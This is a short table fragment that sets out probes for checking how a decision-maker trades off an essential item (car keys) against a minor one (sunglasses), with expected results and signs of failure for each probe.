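| Omit a step | Remove the keys, then the sunglasses, then both. | The value is 0 without the keys and *V* − 2 without only the sunglasses. | The sunglasses earn credit when the keys are missing. |
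| Force a conflict | Allow time to fetch one item, with *V* at 10 and then at 1. | The driver fetches the keys at 10 and stays at home at 1. | The driver sets off in both cases, or in neither. |
| Repeat a small violation | The driver can miss one trip worth 10 to buy new sunglasses, or drive dazzled on the next four trips, then on the next six. | The driver accepts four dazzled trips (a cost of 8) but not six (12). | The choice stays the same however many trips there are. |
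| Change the situation | Let clouds cover the sun, then change only the wording of the norms. | The sunglasses stop mattering under cloud, and new wording changes nothing. | The agent still insists on sunglasses, or rewording changes its choice. |
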